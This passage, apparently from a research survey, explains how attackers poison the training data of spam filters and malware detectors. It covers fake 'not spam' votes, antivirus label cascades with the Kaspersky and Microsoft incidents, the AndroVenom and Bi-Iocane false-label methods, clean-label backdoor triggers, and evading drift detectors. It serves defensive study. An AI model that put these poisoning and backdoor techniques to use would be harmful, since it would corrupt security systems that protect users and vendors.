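If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method flagged, it would wrongly flag 1,700 of every million honest voters. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the provider does with flagged accounts. If the provider only ignores an honest user's reports, it loses a few labels and the user may never notice. Suspending the account would need stronger evidence, because it cuts the user off from their mail.

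Spammers could respond by making the accounts less alike, for example by having them vote at different times or also vote on unrelated mail. Each account then casts fewer useful votes, or the spammer needs more accounts. Clustering and caps therefore support each other, because the cap forces the attacker to use many accounts, and more accounts leave more evidence of coordination.

### Trusting some reporters more than others

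A provider can give more weight to users whose past reports proved correct. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposed a filter that keeps a trust score for each user based on their reporting, designed to detect new campaigns early without being vulnerable to malicious users. Cloudmark, an email filtering company, describes a similar commercial system. It rates a suspicious message by the reputations of the people who reported it, then updates those reputations according to how well each person has identified unwanted content.

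This makes new accounts much less useful to an attacker, because they have no record. It also discards fewer reports from active, reliable users than a cap does. But a patient attacker can build a good record by correctly reporting other people's spam, which is easy and also harms the attacker's competitors. Compromised accounts are a harder problem because their real owners may already have given them a good record.

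Attenberg and colleagues tried to limit the effect of false reports by training a personal filter for each user together with a shared filter, and scoring each message with both. If one user welcomes advertisements that most people reject, the personal filter can learn this preference, and the shared filter stays closer to the common view. On 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users, the combination left 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone when each setup was allowed to block 1% of legitimate mail.

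To simulate malicious users, the researchers randomly labeled all the mail of 20% or 40% of the recipients in a public collection of 75,419 emails. Both kinds of filter became less accurate, but the combined one did better as long as it had enough memory. They argue that random labels are harder to handle than consistently false ones, because a personal filter could learn to reverse the labels of a user who always lies.

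That is true of the liar's own filter, but vote gaming targets the shared one. Random labels favour no particular campaign and many of the errors cancel out, whereas a spammer's accounts all vote the same way. If each account votes only once, its personal filter learns almost nothing, but the shared filter trains on all the votes. The experiment's results therefore apply more to careless or eccentric users than to coordinated spammers.

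A provider can also have people check the reports. Microsoft's Exchange Hosted Services, a filtering service for businesses, sent messages that users marked "not spam" to analysts, who decided whether to release them and whether to change the rules. A Microsoft employee who worked on the service wrote in a post that most of the messages submitted as wrongly blocked were in fact spam. The post does not explain why users submitted them, but it shows how unreliable such reports can be as labels. Human review would catch most "not spam" votes on obvious spam, but it is impractical as the main safeguard for a large webmail service, where, according to Attenberg and colleagues, users label many millions of emails a day.

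### False complaints against legitimate senders

The same accounts can click "spam" on legitimate mail. This is an availability attack, usually targeted at one sender. Li and colleagues simulated a version of it by posting false complaints containing a brand name. On a service with sender reputations, the complaints could also harm mail that looks nothing like the reported messages, because they count against the sender's address or domain.

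A high volume of spam complaints can get a business's mail blocked. In another part of the interview with Risher, which Microsoft's *Final post on interview with the spam chief* discusses, a reader asked what to do about such blocks by Yahoo. Risher described a feedback loop that told commercial senders when Yahoo users marked their messages as spam. An honest sender can use this information to remove people who no longer want the mail, but that does not help if the complaints come from a rival.

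Bursztein calls this abuse feedback weaponization and reports that Google had seen it. His examples come from outside email. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. He also shows a black-market forum post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He lists revenge and covering one's tracks as other motives. These cases make false complaints about email plausible, but they don't show how common such complaints are or how often they succeed.

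Mail providers can protect senders from isolated mistakes by requiring more than one complaint before acting. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* tells users who accidentally report a legitimate message that most providers look for multiple reports. In a 2009 discussion among network operators, Barry Shein estimated that waiting for two complaints about the same source would prevent 99% of the mistaken reports he saw. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that such a rule "can and will be gamed" by spammers who spread their mail over many sources so that each attracts few complaints.

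A threshold of two would also not stop a rival with ten accounts. Raising it to 100 would force the rival to use more accounts, but a spammer could then send more mail from each address before the provider reacted. Caps and trust scores partly avoid this conflict by limiting the influence of suspicious accounts while leaving the threshold low for everyone else.

Bursztein's main advice is not to let feedback trigger punishment directly. A provider should first check whether the complaints are authentic, then combine them with other evidence, such as the mail's content and the sender's history. These checks take time, and real spammers can exploit the delay.

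He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval arranged it. Google had seen many attackers add fake "likes" to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get an innocent user penalised. Similarly, if an email provider blocked every sender that received suspicious "not spam" votes, an attacker could get a competitor's newsletter blocked by casting such votes for it. Discarding the suspicious votes is safer because it leaves the newsletter's reputation unchanged.

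## Corrupting malware labels through antivirus verdicts

Developers of malware detectors get many of their labels from antivirus products, labeling each file by how many scanners flag it. An attacker can submit files that the scanners misjudge, and a detector trained on those verdicts will learn the mistakes. Antivirus companies have also copied one another's verdicts, so one product's error could spread to many others.

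### Why training sets use antivirus verdicts

Malware datasets take their labels from antivirus verdicts mainly because they contain too many files to label by hand. The EMBER2024 collection has 3.2 million labelled files, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 27 working years. The EMBER2024 researchers instead identified files on the day they first reached VirusTotal and later labelled them using the detections listed there. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several other widely used collections whose labels come from VirusTotal or a single antivirus vendor.

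Antivirus products suit this job because much of their detection still relies on signatures, which are patterns, such as short byte sequences, taken from known malware. Comparing a file with a list of signatures is fast and rarely flags harmless software, but it works less well on new malware. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first, so labels based on those first scans would have been wrong. The researchers reduced such errors by making sure that every apparently harmless file was scanned again at least 30 days after its first submission.

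Scanners often disagree, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues note in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, so researchers need a rule for combining their verdicts. Many label a sample malicious when the number of detections reaches a threshold. LAMDA used a threshold of four, and Yang and colleagues describe a threshold of about ten as common. This method is most reliable when scanners make mistakes independently, but many scanners' mistakes are correlated.

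### How one verdict becomes another product's verdict

*MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware collections, gives three main reasons why antivirus products agree: one company owns several of them, one licenses its detection engine to others, or one copies another's results. In the MalDICT data, 11 products used the BitDefender engine, often alongside their own technology. A single bad BitDefender signature could therefore produce enough detections to pass a threshold of ten.

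*ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that identifies malware families, counts matching output from related products as one vote. This corrects for shared ownership and licensing, which are usually public. Copying between vendors is harder to correct for because they have little reason to disclose it.

Statistical evidence suggests that antivirus vendors copy each other's detections. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews earlier studies, one of which found that many products' detections followed those of a leading product. Another identified products that actively changed their detections to match other vendors. But a product that flags a file a week after its competitor may have needed that week to analyse it. A harmless file is a better test of copying, because a correct analysis would give no reason to flag it.

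### The magazine's file and Kaspersky Lab's twenty

A German computer magazine ran such a test in 2009. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes how the magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged the file as malicious.

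Kaspersky Lab repeated the test on a larger scale for a press event in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for 10 of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies detected the 10 falsely flagged files. Later press accounts mixed up the two tests. Reuters wrote in 2015 that Kaspersky Lab had created 10 files, and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributed those 10 files to the magazine.

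The copying was less uniform than "up to 14" suggests. ESET, a competitor whose product flagged none of the files, noted on its blog WeLiveSecurity that several vendors had detected only one or two of them. At least one other company had only marked the files as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Some detections may also have come from heuristics, rules that flag unfamiliar files with suspicious properties. Kaspersky Lab accepted this for some cases. The 10 files without a false detection could have shown how often heuristics alone would flag such a file, but the Securelist post gives no results for them.

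ESET also cited a journalist's report that at least two products later flagged a "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. If the earlier false detections caused this, the error had spread to a new program that resembled the test files. A learned detector can make the same mistake, because it applies what it learned from each training file to similar files.

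Kaspersky Lab blamed the copying on product tests. Magazines ordered cheap comparisons that used up to a million samples, and testers could check only some of them by hand. They classified the rest partly by running several scanners, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose marks if its competitors had flagged it. This gave vendors a reason to follow the majority. ESET replied that the real problem was the failure to validate samples, which a different kind of test would not fix.

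The two companies soon said in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that they agreed on all major points. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operator at the time, Hispasec, had never endorsed using the service to validate samples. People who build training sets now use VirusTotal for much the same purpose.

### Altered copies of Steam, Mail.ru and QQ

In 2012 someone used the same weakness to cause real damage, and Kaspersky Lab was among the victims. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky recounts that for several months the company kept receiving slightly altered copies of three popular programs (the Steam gaming client, the Mail.ru game centre and the QQ messaging client) through VirusTotal and similar channels. Someone had added pieces of malicious code to each copy, apparently where automated systems would look for it.

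Kaspersky Lab's systems classified several dozen of these files as malicious and stored them in its malware database. The verdict was defensible because the files did contain malicious code. In November, the genuine developers released new versions of their programs, and the antivirus system blocked these versions because they were very similar to files in the database. The company then changed its algorithms to prevent such matches, but more altered files arrived throughout 2013.

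This was a targeted availability attack in the Berkeley taxonomy. The attacker did not need to modify the genuine programs or know when their next versions would appear.

### Microsoft's false detections of March 2013

Microsoft suffered a similar attack a few months later. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The investigation found that someone had fed hundreds of specially made files to the company's automated systems on 6 March.

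The files were harmless programs that contained fragments of signatures from Microsoft and other vendors. There were about 300 of them, according to slides from the same conference talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013). Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and automatically generated new signatures. At least one was a "proactive" signature, which can match files other than the original sample, and it matched harmless code. Many other vendors also flagged the files and passed them on. One of Microsoft's partners copied a signature and then had a false positive of its own.

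A second wave began on 29 April with about 2,000 junk files. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses in the signatures, such as one that matched both harmless and malicious files. This wave "almost" caused another false positive. Two of the specially made files also appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that tests antivirus products. Any product that correctly ignored them risked a lower score. According to AV-Test's investigation, vendors had given samples to aggregators, which shared them with testers, who ultimately trusted the vendors.

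Microsoft responded by training its systems to recognise such files and by using narrower signatures for them. It also stopped giving automatic "credit" for detections and asked partners who shared samples to attest to the samples' origin. It searched the previous three months for signs that someone had used the method against a chosen victim and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

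Both incidents are strong evidence about the first half of the attack. Outsiders got false verdicts into automated systems at two large companies, the verdicts spread to similar files, and the systems acted on them without human review. Neither incident shows an attacker corrupting a statistical model, because both systems mainly produced lists of signatures or known files.

VirusTotal later addressed part of the problem with a project called "trusted source", which asked large software makers for copies of the files in their catalogues (VirusTotal, 2015). VirusTotal tells an antivirus vendor when its product flags one of these files, and tags the files it shares so that other vendors can ignore the error and avoid a "snowball effect". Grooten reported in *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) that the project found more than 6,000 false positives in its first week,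 with files from Microsoft alone. But an altered copy of a program is a different file from the one in the catalogue, so the project can reveal the damage to the genuine program but would not necessarily stop the altered copies from getting a malicious label.

### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the company of running a secret campaign of this kind for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They said its researchers had studied rival products to learn how to make them flag good files as malicious, and that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also alleged that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he believed were copying his software.

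Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", and Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete nonsense". The company said its only such experiment was the one in 2010, which it had made public, and that it had been a victim in 2012.

The accusation rests on two anonymous witnesses, who declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to Microsoft's false detections of printer software. The companies named as targets confirmed only that someone had attacked them. AVG's former chief technology officer remembered about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. Avast had found a large range of altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

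Boris Sharov, head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, supported part of the story's background in an interview with KrebsOnSecurity. He said that more than three years earlier, Dr.Web had sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. The laboratory replied that seven antivirus products detected them. A week later, half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged the files. Sharov saw both his company's experiment and Kaspersky Lab's as attempts to expose vendors who followed the leading ones, and said it was not clear to him that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone. He had a commercial interest in the criticism, since some of the vendors he had in mind were outselling Dr.Web.

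No one has established who was responsible. Antivirus companies held a private meeting about the attacks at a conference in Berlin in October 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, participants considered whether the culprit was a rival vendor or a malware author learning how to avoid the main products. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the priority was to fix a vulnerability the whole industry shared.

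### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

The best-known case that explicitly involves machine learning is more recent and less clear. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had taken a sample from the family, created many variants with a tool that rewrites program code, and submitted them to VirusTotal in a short time. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the variants' code was 74% to 98% similar and all had the same compile time.

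Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as part of the ransomware family. MITRE lists the actor as unknown and states that the samples poisoned the data machine learning models use to identify the family, but its record does not name any affected model or report a change in accuracy. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats McAfee's account under the heading "ingest poisoning" and adds no measurements.

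The label is also debatable. A broken copy of ransomware cannot encrypt anything, but its code comes from ransomware, and a vendor might reasonably want to detect it. The variants could still distort a training set by making one family seem far more common than it is, or by training a detector to rely on junk code that working ransomware does not contain. Neither effect has been documented in this case.

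### AndroVenom: false labels for harmless Android apps

Two recent experiments tested the attack's effect on a trained detector. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues made harmless Android apps look malicious to antivirus products. Their method, AndroVenom, adds a tiny file that the products recognise as malware but that does not change what the app does. The file sits in a part of the app that three common feature-extraction methods ignore. The antivirus products therefore label the app malicious, while a detector that uses one of those methods receives the same features as it would from the original app.

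The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 available products. As a control, the team unpacked and repackaged 20,284 apps without adding the file, and no product flagged any of them, so the added file must have caused the detections. VirusTotal deleted the 160 samples at the researchers' request.

They then simulated the effect on five detectors trained on about 33,000 apps. In the indiscriminate attack, 1% of the training set consisted of harmless apps labeled malicious. This seriously harmed only one detector, a neural network set to flag 0.1% of harmless apps, whose detection rate for malware fell from 55% to 43%. The rate for a detector based on decision trees fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, well within the variation between runs. When the detectors could flag 1% of harmless apps, none had its detection rate fall by more than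 about two percentage points.

The targeted attack needed far less data. The researchers added five slightly different versions of TikTok, labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At the 1% false positive setting, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine TikTok app in every run, and the fifth did so in 80% of runs. At the stricter setting, the detectors flagged it in between 0% and 90% of runs. Detection of other apps changed little. The simulation covered only this one target, and the researchers created the variants by editing lists of features and assigned the labels themselves.

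They also tried a defence called Deep k-NN, which compares each training item with its nearest neighbours and looks for labels that don't match. The variants of TikTok were one another's nearest neighbours and all had the same false label, so the defence often found nothing wrong. With 100 variants and the 1% setting, the detectors still flagged TikTok in 90% to 100% of runs. The defence worked better at the stricter setting, but it could make detectors miss much more malware. Even with no attack, it cut the share of malware that one detector found from 67% to 18%.

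### Bi-Iocane: false labels in both directions

AndroVenom depends on a blind spot in the detector and can only make harmless apps look malicious. Bi-Iocane, which Yang and colleagues developed for Windows programs, avoids both restrictions. It relies on the fact that an antivirus signature may depend on only a few bytes. Changing these can reverse the antivirus verdict but barely affects the whole file's structure, code or overall mix of bytes, which a learned detector usually uses.

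Bi-Iocane changed about nine bytes per million on average to make malware look harmless to one antivirus product. In a one-megabyte file, nine altered bytes change the share of any byte value by at most 0.0009 percentage points, so the altered file and the original look almost identical to a detector that uses these shares. If the training set contains many such copies labelled harmless, the detector learns to treat the original malware as harmless too, and the attacker can then use it unaltered. The attacker can also take a harmless program and add short byte patterns that antivirus products associate with malware, so that the detector learns to block the original program.

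In the Berkeley taxonomy, the first version is an integrity attack and the second an availability attack. Both are targeted, and neither requires knowledge of the detector. The attacker only needs to submit files to antivirus products and see the verdicts. Unlike in clean-label attacks, the planted files carry false labels, which the attacker gets the antivirus products to assign.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 13 antivirus products. On average, it reversed the verdict on 91% of the malware they tried. Making harmless files look malicious worked on only 10 of the products, where it succeeded 86% of the time on average.

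Next, the team trained eight detectors of quite different designs on about 169,000 files plus the planted ones. They chose 60 targets, half malware and half harmless, all of which the detectors classified correctly before the attack. For each target they planted between 5 and 100 near-identical copies. The antivirus labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from all 13 products, with a file counting as harmless only if none of the 13 flagged it. The attack succeeded if the retrained detector misclassified the original target:

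| Planted copies per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-product labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.4% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 1.0% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.9% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.7% | 97.9% | 92.08% |

The headline success rate of 92.08% came from detectors trained on copies of all 60 targets at once. Each target's copies made up 0.06% of the training data, and all the copies together made up 3.7%. The team also attacked two files separately, the WannaCry ransomware and a program from Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 copies of just one of these files in the training set, all eight detectors misclassified it. This suggests that poisoning 0.06% of the data can be enough by itself, but the evidence comes from only two targets.

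The attack had almost no effect on overall accuracy. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43% without poisoning and 97.37% with copies of all 60 targets under the 13-product labels. The largest average drop in any setting was 0.15 percentage points. The test set contained about 48,000 files, so getting all 60 targets wrong would lower a detector's accuracy by only about 0.12 points. An operator who checks only overall accuracy after retraining would probably release the poisoned detector.

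### Six defences against Bi-Iocane

Yang and colleagues tried six existing defences against the strongest version of the attack. Five of them rank training files by how suspicious they are, and the team removed the top 5% from each class. With the 13-product labels, the most effective of the five was loss-based filtering, which ranks files by how well the model fits their labels. It reduced the attack's average success rate only from 92.08% to 82.14%.

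Because the attacker had supplied only 3.7% of the data and the filters discarded 5%, the filters could have removed every planted file if they had ranked the files correctly. They failed because the planted files did not stand out. Each was a valid program, close to other files in the training set, and its false label matched the labels of its many copies.

The sixth defence divides the training data into five parts, trains a detector on each and combines their votes. This helps when the planted files reach only a minority of the parts. With 100 copies of each target, every part receives about 20, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

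Some results varied considerably by detector. Loss-based filtering cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 55% for one detector that converts programs into images. For another, which reads raw bytes, the attack succeeded more often with three of the six defences than with none. Differences of a few points between defences may therefore be due to chance.

None of the six specifically limits the number of near-identical files, although Yang and colleagues recommend doing so. The table suggests that a limit would help but might have to be very strict. Even with five copies per target, the attack succeeded 56% of the time. Five copies also sufficed against TikTok in the AndroVenom simulation when the detectors could flag 1% of harmless apps. (Other ways to screen new data come up in a later section.)

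### What happened on VirusTotal itself

Yang and colleagues measured all these success rates after adding the falsely labeled files directly to the training set. They did not test whether the files would survive origin checks, duplicate filters, later re-scans or manual review. They also ran the 13 antivirus products on their own computers, where Bi-Iocane could test files repeatedly. VirusTotal, by contrast, has more than 70 products and restricts queries.

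A smaller test on VirusTotal produced very different results for the two versions of the attack. The researchers submitted 30 harmless programs before and after altering them, and the average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9, well above a threshold of ten. The altered programs could easily have been labelled malicious in a training set built from VirusTotal's verdicts.

The researchers did the same with 30 malware samples. The average number of detections fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still clearly enough to label the files malicious under any usual threshold. Yang and colleagues estimate that reversing about 70 verdicts would still require changing less than 0.1% of a file, but they did not demonstrate this. So far, only the attack on harmless software has produced the necessary false labels on VirusTotal.

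It is also uncertain whether those labels would last. Waiting a month before using a verdict, as was done for EMBER2024's apparently harmless files, gives vendors time to correct their mistakes, but also to copy one another. Dr.Web's two clean files went from seven detections to being detected by half of all products in a week, and the magazine's file had more than 20 detections after several months. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that vendors had since become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

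## Planting triggers in harmless files and getting them chosen for retraining

An attacker can also poison a malware detector without any false labels, using a clean-label backdoor attack. The attacker adds the same inconspicuous pattern, called a backdoor trigger, to many harmless files and submits them to the services from which security companies collect training data. Antivirus products correctly label the files as harmless. If enough of the files enter the training set, the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of safety and later misses malware that carries it. In the Berkeley taxonomy this is a causative integrity attack, and it works like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes with the classes reversed.

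AndroVenom and Bi-Iocane worked only while antivirus products mislabeled the planted files, so a later scan or a careful analyst could undo the damage. Rescanning and manual review don't help against a clean-label backdoor, because the planted files are harmless and the attacker wants them labeled that way. However, the attacker must later add the trigger to any malware the backdoor is meant to protect, whereas Bi-Iocane could protect the original malware unaltered.

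### The first experiments

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) were among the first to test such attacks on malware detectors, in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Writing before Bi-Iocane, they considered it impossible for an outsider to control the verdicts of several independent antivirus engines, so they did not change the labels.

Their triggers were combinations of values for a few of the features that a detector examines. To find influential features, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushed a verdict towards "malicious" or "harmless". They then chose either rare values or values that already occur together in many harmless files. Rare values give the attacker more influence, because few other training files have the same values but a different label. Common combinations have less influence but are harder to notice.

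The team attacked four kinds of detector and counted only malware that the detector had recognised before the attack:

| Files | Collection | Detector | Poisoning rate | Malware with the trigger that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 600,000 training files | LightGBM (decision trees) | 1% | over 97% |
| Windows programs | the same | neural network | 1% | 95% |
| PDF documents | 10,000 files | random forest (decision trees) | 1.5% | 79% |
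| Android apps | about 129,000 apps | linear classifier | 2% | 57% |

A trigger of eight features out of 2,351 was enough to get malware past LightGBM. Even when only 0.25% of the training files (1,500) were poisoned, the best trigger got more than half of the malware through. LightGBM's accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so testing it on such files would reveal almost nothing.

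The two Windows results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless training files. Real programs are less flexible, since some changes would break them and others would alter several features at once. The researchers found 17 features that they could change independently in real Windows files. With only these, the stronger triggers got roughly 40% to 55% of the malware past LightGBM at a poisoning rate of 1%. (For the PDFs and Android apps, they limited themselves to changes that real files allow from the start.)

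Knowing less about the model did not hurt the attacker much. The 40% to 55% range includes an attacker who could only query the detector and one who designed the trigger on a different type of model. A much weaker attacker, who had a different model and 20% of the training data and used the less noticeable kind of trigger, got only about 11% of the malware through, but about 40% when they supplied 4% of the training set.

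Severi and colleagues also ran altered Windows files in a sandbox. All the harmless files kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still behaved maliciously. An attacker who writes new malware could design it around the trigger, so this loss matters less than it seems. Every version of the attack also requires the attacker to know which features the detector uses, which is a more serious limitation.

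### Stronger poison from files that resemble malware

Rare values make a trigger effective but also conspicuous. Severi and colleagues tried a filter called Isolation Forest, which looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest. Run on the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 planted files with rare-value triggers, but it also discarded more than 11,000 genuine harmless files. When the triggers blended in, it found only about 200 of the 6,000 planted files. But these triggers were much weaker, getting only 15% to 17% of the malware through when the attacker could change just the 17 features.

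Recent work suggests that an attacker can recover much of the lost strength by choosing the right files to carry the trigger. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, compared randomly chosen harmless files with harmless files that resemble malware. They used an older and a newer collection of Windows programs, LightGBM detectors and a poisoning rate of 1%:

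| Trigger values | Files that carry the trigger | Success, 2018 data | Success, 2024 data | Planted files the filter found, 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | random | 78% | 16% | 100% |
| Rare | similar to malware | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Often found together | random | 29% | 11% | 4% |
| Often found together | similar to malware | 79% | 99% | 1% |

With randomly chosen files, the attack worked far less well on the newer data, so results from the older collection may overstate the threat from a careless attacker. With files similar to malware, the difference mostly disappeared. These figures are averages of three runs, and the runs behind the 79% varied widely. The team edited lists of features instead of building working programs, so some triggers might be hard to put into real files.

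The choice of files matters because training changes a model most where its prediction is most wrong. With the logarithmic loss that many detectors use, a file labelled harmless pushes the score down in proportion to its current malware probability, so a file that scores 0.6 pushes 60 times as hard as one that scores 0.01. Planted files that already look harmless therefore have little effect on training, and the detector may not learn the trigger from them. When the files look malicious but are labelled harmless, the detector can fit those labels by associating the trigger with harmless files, since the trigger is the one feature that all the planted files share.

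Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, took this idea further by altering harmless programs until a detector scored them as more suspicious, and then adding the trigger. They studied detectors that an operator updates with new files instead of training from scratch. Such a detector already recognises most harmless files, so it is especially unlikely to learn a trigger added to them. Altering the programs first made the attack much more effective, especially when the attacker supplied little of the data, and antivirus products still labelled the altered programs as harmless. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works but must be able to submit files to it and see their scores.

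### Protecting one file

Most attackers don't need a trigger that works for all malware. A backdoor that works only for some malware might be harder to find, and researchers tried to build one in two studies.

In *Being Single Has Benefits*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to protect a single malware file from detection. They argued that a defender can easily notice when a detector starts missing a whole malware family (a group of related samples) by testing 20 known members of each family after every retraining. In their experiments, this check caught about 99% of attacks protecting whole families but was useless against attacks protecting single files.

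To protect one malware file, the attacker added a trigger to the harmless files most similar to it. Across tests on 23,400 malware files from 234 families, the attacker had to supply an average of 7.5% of the training set to hide a file completely from a neural network, and 8.7% to hide it from LightGBM. The detectors' overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a test with real samples of the WannaCry ransomware, poisoning 8% of the training data hid the altered samples from the detectors.

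These poisoning rates are very high. In a training set of 600,000 files, 7.5% is 45,000 files, and the researchers estimated that an attacker would need a few million in practice. Bi-Iocane hid a chosen file with false labels on only 0.06% of the training data. The experiments used different detectors and methods, so the figures are not directly comparable, but hiding a single file seems to take much more poisoned data when the labels are correct.

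It is also unclear how narrow this backdoor was. Shapira and colleagues showed that the detectors still caught other malware that lacked the trigger. They did not report whether the trigger would have hidden other malware from the detectors too, as the triggers of Severi and colleagues did.

### Protecting one malware family

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) did test this in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. They noted that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. One author's samples usually share features, so the researchers searched for a trigger that works only in combination with those features. The detector should still flag other malware that contains the trigger.

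They used about 150,000 Android apps and a neural network, with a poisoning rate of only 0.1%, or about 100 planted apps. The attack got between 74% and 98% of the chosen family's malware through in tests on ten families. It was less consistent at leaving other malware exposed:

| Protected family | Its malware that got through | Other malware with the trigger that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% |
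| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% |

Cussul shares many features with other malware, so a trigger that complements its features also complements theirs.

Even this partial selectivity made the backdoor hard to detect. The researchers tried MNTD, a tool that learns to recognise backdoored models from thousands of clean and deliberately backdoored ones. Given one of each, it ranked the backdoored model as more suspicious about 92% of the time for an attack by Severi and colleagues. It did little better than chance on the narrower backdoors, including the one for Cussul, partly because it had learned from backdoors that protect any malware.

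The figures in the table assume an attacker who has all the training data and knows the design of the neural network. Using the wrong network design made little difference in tests on three families. The success rate ranged from 49% to 95% with 10% of the data, and from 78% to 93% with 20%. The attacker still had to know the features the detector uses, as in the experiments of Severi and colleagues. The attack on single files needs no access to the model, but finding the harmless files most similar to the target also requires some idea of what the detector measures.

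Yang, Chen and colleagues also split the apps at random into training and test sets, instead of training on older apps and testing on newer ones. The protected malware therefore had not changed since the attacker designed the trigger. A trigger that depends on the features of one family might stop working as that family evolves.

### How drift detectors choose files for analysts

All of these experiments put the planted files directly into the training set. That is reasonable if an operator trains on everything that arrives and takes labels from antivirus products. An operator who relies on analysts has to choose which files to label. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Such a company can use a drift detector for active learning. The detector is a second model that picks the most unusual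 files for analysts to label.

The attacker's planted files must look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them for the training set. The malware that later carries the same trigger must look ordinary enough to avoid selection, because an analyst would recognise it as malware. The attacker has to hope that retraining makes the trigger look ordinary.

CADE and Transcendent are two well-known drift detectors that measure unusualness differently. CADE, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) developed, compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of files in the same class close together and those of files in different classes far apart. CADE then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each class, relative to the typical distance for that class. A file that is unusually far from every centre counts as drifting.

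Transcendent, the system of Barbero and colleagues, measures how well a file fits a class. One common measure is the distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, where a file deep on the harmless side fits the harmless class well. Transcendent then calculates the share of training files in the class that fit no better than the new file. This share is the file's p-value for that class. From the p-values it derives two scores:

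credibility = p-value for the predicted class

confidence = 1 − highest p-value for any other class

Suppose the detector classifies a file as harmless. If 60% of the harmless training files fit that class no better than this file does, its credibility is 0.60. If 5% of the malicious files fit the malicious class no better than this file does, its confidence is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. The product of the two is 0.57. Another file with p-values of 0.03 for the harmless class and 0.02 for the malicious class would score 0.03 × 0.98, or about 0.03. Transcendent would pick this second file for an analyst first because it resembles neither class.

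The two methods can give different results for the same file. A file with extreme feature values may lie on the harmless side of the boundary but much farther from it than the other harmless files. CADE would rate it as unusual because it is far from the centre, but Transcendent might rate it as a very clear case.

### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested whether a backdoor could get malware past both the classifier and the drift detector, using one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. In most experiments, analysts examined the 500 most unusual files from one month, out of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps. The attack succeeded only if the classifier judged the malware harmless and the drift detector did not place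 it among those 500.

The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models to design the trigger. Every planted file was harmless and correctly labelled. After adding these files, the researchers retrained both the classifier and the drift detector.

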